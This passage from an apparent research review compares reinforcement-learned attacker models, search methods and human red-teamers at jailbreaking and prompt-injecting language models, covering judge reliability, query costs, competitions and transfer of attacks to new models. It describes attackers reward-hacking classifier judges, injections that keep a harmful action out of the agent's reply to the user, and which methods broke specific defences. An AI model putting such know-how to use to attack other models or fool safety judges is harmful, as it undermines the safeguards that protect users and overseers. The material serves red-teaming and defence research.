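Chen and colleagues measure success partly by keyword matching, which counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of a list of stock refusal phrases. On Llama-2-70B, PAIR scored 42.5% and RLbreaker 10.1% by this measure, but with GPT-4 as the judge, RLbreaker scored 52.5% and PAIR 0.9%. Keyword matching can count a useless answer as a success because it contains no refusal phrase. It also misses harmful answers that come with a refusal in the same reply, which RLbreaker's prompts often produced.

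Even among better judges, the choice of judge can also change which method wins. In *RL-ATTACK*, PAIR did three times as well as the trained attacker on GPT-5.4-mini with Llama Guard 4 as the judge, but one-fifth as well with OpenAI's Moderation API.

The judge is a particular concern for TRACE because the HarmBench classifier supplied the training reward and also scored the test. For this reason, He and colleagues had two other models re-judge all the attacks. The table gives average ASR@1 in per cent.

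| Method | HarmBench classifier | LlamaGuard 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 20.1 | 34.4 | 20.7 |
| ActorAttack | 36.6 | 38.3 | 41.2 |
| X-Teaming | 38.4 | 43.9 | 36.7 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 40.9 | 43.9 | 32.2 |
| Siren | 64.8 | 67.7 | 67.4 |
| TROJail | 70.0 | 71.4 | 62.4 |
| TRACE, two targets | 87.1 | 86.0 | 77.7 |

Every trained attacker in the table stays well ahead of every search method, whichever model is the judge, although some rankings change under GPT-4o, where a different search method does best and Siren overtakes TROJail. TRACE's lead over the best search method shrinks from 46 points with its own training judge to 42 with LlamaGuard 4 and 37 with GPT-4o. Some of the nine points that TRACE loses under GPT-4o may reflect overfitting to the HarmBench classifier. But AutoDAN-Turbo loses almost as much even though it has no weights to overfit, so GPT-4o's stricter standard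 probably explains a good part of the fall.

A judge's errors also inflate the scores of methods that make more attempts. If a judge wrongly passes one harmless answer in a hundred, and its mistakes are independent, a method with no real successes would score 1% with a single try per request and 63% if it could try up to 100 times, stopping at the first pass. RLbreaker is exposed to this problem because it stops as soon as GPT-4 judges an answer a success, and GPT-4 also supplies the final score. Chen and colleagues partly checked for this by giving the other methods the same stopping rule on Llama-2-7B. GCG gained 7.5 points and the rest gained less than three, leaving all of them well short of RLbreaker. The check doesn't show how many of RLbreaker's successes a person would accept.

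### Reward hacking

An attacker can engage in reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. A flaw in the judge may be easier to find than a flaw in the target. Nasr and colleagues warn that attacks can fool the classifiers often used as judges, because these are also machine-learning models. They checked all their own attacks by hand to make sure none exploited a weakness in the scoring.

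Wallace and colleagues describe a similar problem in direct prompt injection, where programs check whether the target has broken a rule. Their attackers often look for ambiguous cases. In one, the attacker made an ordinary request, and the checking program would have counted a proper answer as a violation even though the target had not been tricked.

Search methods can also exploit a bad judge, since they keep whatever scores highest. But a search usually has to find the flaw again for each case, while a trained attacker stores it in its weights and can use it every time. This makes reward hacking a particular problem for studies of transfer, because an attacker that has learned to fool the judge may appear to transfer well to every target that judge scores. Scoring with a judge that played no part in training, as He and colleagues did, is a good safeguard, but reading a sample of the answers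 is better because two judges built in similar ways may share a flaw.

### When does training pay for itself?

Let T be the number of queries used in training, r the number that the trained attacker then needs per case, and s the number that a search method needs per case. Over n cases, the trained attacker uses T + nr queries and the search uses ns. The totals are equal when

n = T / (s − r)

Suppose, with invented figures, that training takes T = 100,000 queries, search takes s = 60 queries per case, and the trained attacker takes r = 5. Training then uses fewer total queries than search after 100,000 / (60 - 5), or about 1,818 cases. Search is therefore the better choice for someone with a few hundred requests to test, while training suits a developer who runs thousands of cases on every new model.

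Transfer spreads the training queries, T, over several targets. If the same attacker works equally well on ten models, it breaks even after about 182 cases on each, instead of 1,818 on one. Imperfect transfer raises that number. If the attacker needed 15 queries per case instead of five, the break-even point would be 222 cases per model. If it needed 10,000 queries of continued training on each of nine new models, training would take 190,000 queries in total and the break-even point would be about 345 cases per model. Both are still far below the 1,818 cases per model needed if a new attacker were trained from scratch for each.

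The formula assumes that both methods succeed equally often, which they rarely do. One way round this is to count successes instead of cases. If the trained attacker succeeds in a share a of cases and the search in a share b, the average cost of a success is r/a for the attacker and s/b for the search, and training pays off after

T / (s/b − r/a)

successes.

He and colleagues give enough detail to roughly estimate these quantities for TRACE. Training runs for 130 steps, each with four requests and eight conversations per request, for a total of 4,160 conversations and one pass through the 520 training requests. At an average of 3.16 target calls per conversation, T is about 13,100. This excludes the validation runs and the ordinary GRPO run that supplies TRACE's profile of successful attacks. Including the GRPO run would nearly double the total if it lasted as long.

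After training, TRACE needs about three calls per attempt and succeeds about 85% of the time, or roughly 3.5 calls per success. PAIR uses up to five calls and succeeds 20% of the time, or about 25 calls per success. At these rates, TRACE makes up for the calls used in training after roughly 600 successes. The three benchmarks contain only 414 requests, on which TRACE would succeed about 350 times, so on one pass against one target, PAIR uses fewer calls per success when training is included. Using the trained attacker on a second model that it beats about as often would bring the total to around 700 successes, and TRACE would then use fewer calls than PAIR.

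This estimate favors PAIR because it assumes that PAIR would keep needing the same number of calls per success. PAIR would succeed on about 80 of the 414 requests, and more calls might not work on the other 330. For someone who needs a harmful answer to one particular request, or a developer who wants to know how many requests are at risk, TRACE's higher success rate may matter more than the number of calls it needs.

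A standard GCG run takes 500 steps and tests 512 candidates at each step, as Nasr and colleagues note, so it evaluates 256,000 candidates to produce one 20-token suffix. That is almost twenty times the number of target calls in TRACE's main training run. The two counts aren't quite equivalent, because GCG scores short candidates on the attacker's own copy of the model, while TRACE holds whole conversations. A GCG suffix may also work on more than one request, which would spread its evaluations over those requests, just as training calls are spread over a trained attacker's later requests.

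Which model receives the queries can matter as much as how many there are. If a trained attacker has learned on an open model, the company that runs the real target sees none of the training queries, only the r queries per case, so the attack takes few queries to that target from the first case onwards. PAIR and the scripted methods normally send all their failed attempts to the real target.

GPT-Red's training run was so large that very few organisations have enough models and test cases to spread its cost over. OpenAI does, and it also uses GPT-Red's attacks to train its next model.

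### What does training add to a strong model?

A capable language model can attack another without being trained to, and it can learn from its failures during an attack if it sees them. Wallace and colleagues measured how much this feedback helps in a direct prompt-injection test, where the attacker had to make a GPT-5-series model break its system or developer instructions. They compared an attacker that made N independent attempts (best-of-N sampling) with one that made N attempts in sequence and could read the results of each before writing the next. For the same number of queries, the sequential attacker succeeded in more cases, and its advantage was largest when the query budget was large.

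The attacker in this experiment was a prompted model with frozen weights, so the result shows the value of feedback, not of reinforcement learning. A trained attacker that reads the target's replies should therefore be compared with an untrained one that can also read them. Otherwise, the measured benefit of training will include gains that come from feedback.

Wallace and colleagues ran that fairer comparison between GPT-Red and GPT-5.5, the model from which GPT-Red was trained. On indirect prompt injections against GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5's success rate rose significantly when it had access to the target, but GPT-Red did better at the same number of calls. GPT-Red also tended to make more calls, so comparing the two without matching calls would have mixed skill with persistence. GPT-Red also led on the harder data-theft tasks, although the researchers measured effort there by the amount of text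 the attacker wrote instead of by queries. Since GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5's weights, its training is the likely cause of the difference.

Some of what GPT-Red learned is how to search. It can write and run code to produce variants of an attack, and in one example it found a secret number by repeatedly narrowing down the possibilities. Trained attackers and search methods are therefore less distinct than the tables above suggest. GPT-Red also had unusually good access to its targets. After a test attack, it could often see everything the target had done, the probabilities the target had assigned to its words, and feedback from judges. An outsider attacking a commercial product would see much less, and might lose some of the benefit.

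Trained attackers were also more useful for defence. In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained target models against three attackers: a prompted model, a prompted model that could test its attacks on the target, and a model that learned by self-play. The targets trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and became the most robust to direct prompt injection.

The evidence on jailbreaks is less clear. MUSE-A, Crescendo and ActorAttack all used GPT-4o to plan or write the attacks and had average success rates between 22% and 37%, while a trained three-billion-parameter model averaged 85%. So training can more than make up for a large difference in size. But GPT-4o is an old model, it had to follow a prescribed attack method, and its safety training may have made it less compliant as an attacker. Panfilov and colleagues' prompted attackers, which had no safety training,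 did better the more capable they were. A current reasoning model with the same freedom might close much of the gap. A proper test would follow the GPT-Red comparison and measure one strong model before and after training, with the same number of queries each time.

### Where search does as well or better

With a large enough budget, search can match the success rates of trained attackers. Nasr and colleagues' gradient method beat RPO, a defence that adds a protective passage to the model's prompt, on 96% of HarmBench requests, close to their trained attacker's 98%. Against Meta-SecAlign, which defends against prompt injection, their search succeeded 96% of the time on AgentDojo, and RL-Hammer's best attackers came close to 100% on the easier-to-score InjecAgent cases. When both methods break a defence almost every time, the useful comparison is how many queries each one needs.

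Another advantage of using a language model to run the search is that the user can describe the defence to it. Nasr and colleagues' search beat MELON, another defence against prompt injection, in 76% of cases without information about how MELON worked. Once they gave the language model a full description, it quickly found a strategy aimed at MELON's design and succeeded in 95%. The weights of an attacker trained on other targets don't contain this information. A large attacker may be able to use the same description, since Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red follows high-level guidance well, but there is less reason to expect this from an attacker with three billion parameters.

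Search outperforms trained attackers most clearly on Heads of Security, the defence that limits a model's attention to untrusted text. Gradient search, which uses the model's weights, eventually broke the defence more than half the time, while attackers trained with RL-Hammer succeeded too rarely to learn. Gradient search can start improving before its first success because it uses the weights to measure whether a failed attempt came closer than the last one.

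Shilov and colleagues had an AI system rewrite that search method specifically to attack Heads of Security. Like training, this kind of automated research takes effort up front. It produces an improved algorithm that anyone can run on new cases, so the break-even formula applies with the research as T. The algorithm's value also depends on transfer, since an algorithm tuned to one defence may be as closely tied to it as an attacker trained on a single target.

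## How do trained attackers compare with human red-teamers?

OpenAI tested a trained attacker, GPT-Red, on scenarios that human red-teamers had already attempted, and GPT-Red succeeded far more often. However, the test covered prompt injection, not jailbreaks, and GPT-Red and the humans worked under different conditions. Jailbreak studies compare people with search methods, user-written scripts or automatic translation, so they give only indirect evidence about trained attackers.

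### A crowd against a search method

Besides training an attacker, Nasr and colleagues ran a public prompt-injection competition with 40 challenges, $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. Each challenge combined a user's task with an attacker's task from the AgentDojo benchmark, and competitors wrote the text that the agent would read. They could watch the agent work, revise the text and try again. They didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defence.

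Human competitors beat every challenge. The researchers' search method succeeded within 800 queries in 69% of the 29 scenarios that both it and the competitors attacked. In each of those scenarios, at least one person succeeded.

The 100% success rate is for the red-teamers as a group. As many as several hundred people tried each scenario, and only one had to succeed. If 100 people each had an independent 5% chance of beating a scenario, at least one of them would succeed 99.4% of the time. Individual submissions often had a much lower chance than 5%. When the MELON defence guarded Gemini 2.5 Flash, only 0.3% of submissions worked.

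Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, six percentage points more than the search, which did better than the other two. That gap is about two scenarios, so the search and the best individual were nearly level. Effort also differed, since people worked harder on some scenarios than others and the search had only one run at each. Nasr and colleagues think several independent runs would help the search considerably, because its results vary a lot from run to run.

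These results do not cover trained attackers. The researchers tested their trained attacker on four defences and used people to attack the others, so no defence faced both. The search is a poor substitute for a trained attacker because it starts afresh in each scenario, while a trained attacker keeps what it has learned, as people do.

The scoring rules also make the success rate per submission hard to interpret. A successful prompt earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, so people who had already found a working prompt had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions. Some of their failed submissions were attempts to shorten a prompt that already worked.

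### GPT-Red against people

OpenAI's comparison uses a different competition, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. The targets were agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer.

OpenAI made an internal copy of the scenarios, removed the human-written attacks and had its own models write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%, according to OpenAI's post about the model. GPT-5.5, the model GPT-Red was trained from, roughly matched people when it had to write a single attack without testing it. It did much better when it could test drafts, so some of GPT-Red's lead over people probably comes from testing rather than training.

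The 13% looks more like the average success rate of individual human attacks than the share of scenarios in which at least one person succeeded. In the original competition, that share was 35% for Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, though OpenAI's copy may include only some of the scenarios. If 13% is the average, the test compares GPT-Red's result after many drafts with the result of a typical human attack.

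The success rate in this competition depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Competitors could try an attack, read the agent's response and then decide whether to submit it for judging. They succeeded in 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

The two sides also differed in how much they could learn about the target. The organisers added GPT-5.1 at the start of the second wave, so people had less time with it. Successful attacks on several other models became more frequent after somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because people had found attacks they could reuse. Only GPT-5.1 may have received too few attempts to reach that stage.

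GPT-Red was tested on the scenarios months later, after training against OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5. GPT-5.1 seems to have been left out of that training, which would make the 84% a transfer result, but GPT-Red had trained against closely related models. It also often gets more detailed feedback on its drafts than the human competitors got.

In most scenarios, a human red-teamer's attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and then gave the user a final answer that didn't reveal it. On the more robust models, only 24% to 46% of the attacks that triggered the action also kept it out of the final answer. If OpenAI's copy judged the action alone, people faced a test two to four times as strict. That wouldn't explain the whole gap, since four times 13% is only 52%.

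The query comparison in the appendix to Wallace and colleagues' paper includes GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 but no human red-teamers, so it can't show whether a person with the same number of calls and the same feedback would do as well as GPT-Red.

The researchers caution that GPT-Red isn't universally better than people, who may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it doesn't consider. This test gave no credit for such discoveries. The organisers had already chosen the agent's task, the harmful action and where the attack would go, and those choices are a large part of a red-teamer's job.

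### People and automation on jailbreaks

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), commissioned experts attacked four defences in conversations of several messages and succeeded markedly more often than six automated attacks. But few automated attacks at the time could use more than one message, and developers mostly tested their defences against single messages, so the experts' advantage may have come as much from the format as from their skill.

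Trained attackers such as TRACE have since adopted that format, so a new comparison with experts would have to allow both sides conversations of the same length.

In a more recent study, *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), human red-teamers still did better, getting harmful responses 75.82% of the time compared with 59.84% for automatically translated prompts. The difference was larger in Afrikaans, at 89.39% against 69.35%. In Kiswahili there was no significant difference, but only one person did the red-teaming.

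Some of the translators did no better than the automated system. The system's success was also strongly correlated with the quality of its translations, so people may have done better partly because they wrote better Afrikaans, not because they devised better attacks. A trained attacker fluent in these languages might narrow the gap, but the study didn't test one.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a website with 30 challenges in which users try to break language models, for example by extracting a secret. The challenges mix jailbreaking with prompt injection and data extraction. Users who automated at least some of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand.

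When people succeeded by hand, they were faster, taking a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated solutions. Mulla and colleagues point out that this is partly selection, since people rarely write a script for a challenge they can solve in a minute. Selection also complicates the comparison of success rates, because users chose whether to automate, and those able to write a script were probably more experienced to begin with.

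The researchers also identified automation partly by how many requests a user sent and how quickly. Persistent users' work could therefore be classified as automated, and persistence helps people solve challenges with or without a script. The automation consisted of users' own scripts, not attackers trained by reinforcement learning.

Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable models make better attackers, and they cite earlier work in which the best language models performed about as well as experienced human red-teamers. They also note that people often miss highly effective inputs that look unnatural, which methods with access to a model's weights can find. So a person and a program with similar success rates may find different weaknesses.

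### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has broken every model it has tried to jailbreak. This 100% success rate doesn't show which safeguards are stronger, so the institute's researchers also look at how long each jailbreak takes them.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Xander Davies says the team needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. A universal jailbreak reliably gets harmful help with a process that requires many exchanges, not just one bad answer.

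That is a roughly 40-fold increase, but the ten minutes don't include the time needed to invent an attack, because the team used a public one it already knew. The time also depends on the subject. For one model, the team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Times for the latest models from different companies ranged from around 30 minutes to five hours.

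Davies credits most of the progress to companies' deliberate investment in classifiers and robustness training. He sees little evidence that models have become harder to jailbreak simply by becoming more capable. He also expects attacks to become more sophisticated, as his own team's have, so the time needed to jailbreak a given model may fall once someone finds a better method.

These hours aren't purely human effort, because OpenAI says the institute's testers used both manual red-teaming and automated attacks to find universal jailbreaks against the company's monitoring systems. The tests led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI gave the testers custom configurations to make their work easier, so they had more help than someone attacking the public product would have had.

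A trained attacker's results on HarmBench can't be converted into hours of expert red-teaming, because an attack on HarmBench succeeds if it gets one harmful answer, while a universal jailbreak has to work across many requests. In about 1,700 hours, Anthropic's red-teamers found only one high-risk strategy against its latest classifiers, and it failed on at least one of the eight test questions.

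### Attempts, time and cost

Success per attempt is the closest thing to a shared measure for human and trained attackers. Dziemian and colleagues divide successful attacks by all attempts, including those that competitors never submitted. OpenAI uses a similar per-query measure for GPT-Red, on scenarios copied from that study. Human success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while GPT-Red's were about 3% to 4% on the GPT-5.6 models.

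The human and GPT-Red rates have no target in common. The competition came before GPT-5.6, and OpenAI's series of per-query rates for GPT-Red starts with GPT-5.3. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, while the competition's targets hadn't been trained on the attacks people wrote during it. A per-query rate for GPT-Red on GPT-5.1 would be much more comparable to the human rate on that model.

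None of these studies times people and a trained attacker on the same task, so we can't tell which is faster. He et al. trained an attacker against a small open model in about four hours, less time than the UK experts needed for one jailbreak of a well-guarded commercial model, but the targets are too different for the times to be comparable.

Costs are also hard to compare. The competition had a $40,000 prize pool and produced 8,648 successful attacks, which works out to less than $5 in prizes per attack. That figure leaves out the organisers' work and nearly all of the competitors' time. GPT-Red required a training run on the scale of those used for OpenAI's main models.

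Successes in the competition rose roughly in line with attempts, so another thousand successes would probably have taken about as much work as the previous thousand. People, like search methods, are therefore likely to be cheaper than a trained attacker for a small test, but not for a developer that constantly needs new attacks.

### Novelty

Wallace and colleagues present one of GPT-Red's attack strategies as a new discovery. In the late-2025 competition, people used what Dziemian and colleagues classify as the same strategy nearly 14,000 times. Its average success rate was 4.3%, the highest of the 27 strategies Dziemian and colleagues identified. GPT-Red's direct injections of this kind succeeded at least 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. It isn't clear whether GPT-Red or people found the strategy first, and two attacks with the same label may differ in important ways.

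The search used by Nasr and colleagues seems to have been less original. They looked through its attacks and noticed no completely new strategy, although they describe this as a quick impression. The search succeeded by applying known ideas persistently, and the same may be true of much human red-teaming.

A language model can propose attack methods that work about as well as human-designed ones. In experiments with *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), an automated jailbreaking system, a library of human-designed methods had a success rate of 75%, compared with 78% for a library proposed by the system's own agent. Combining the two worked better than using either alone. However, these success rates don't show that the agent's methods were new, and no people competed against the system.

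### Reuse on a new model

Human attacks transfer unevenly, much as trained attackers do. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

This fits the idea that attacks found on a strong target transfer better, although 44 is a small number and competitors could adapt an attack from one model to another. Some of the best attacks also came from very few people. One person contributed a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

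Replayed human attacks succeed less often on newer models. In one comparison, 16% of the attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the competition, and 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the second figure includes attacks that people had written specifically for that model. When OpenAI replayed human attacks from the competition on GPT-5.6, none worked. One appeared to work, but a person who checked it found a grading error.

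GPT-Red still had some success against GPT-5.6, but it was writing new attacks, while the human competitors' old attacks stayed the same. The competitors could have written new ones too. Similarly, Yin and colleagues' attacker kept most of its success on the next version of Muse-Spark because it could write new prompts even with its weights frozen. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to invite the same competitors back to attack the new model, with the same number of queries and the same feedback as the trained attacker.
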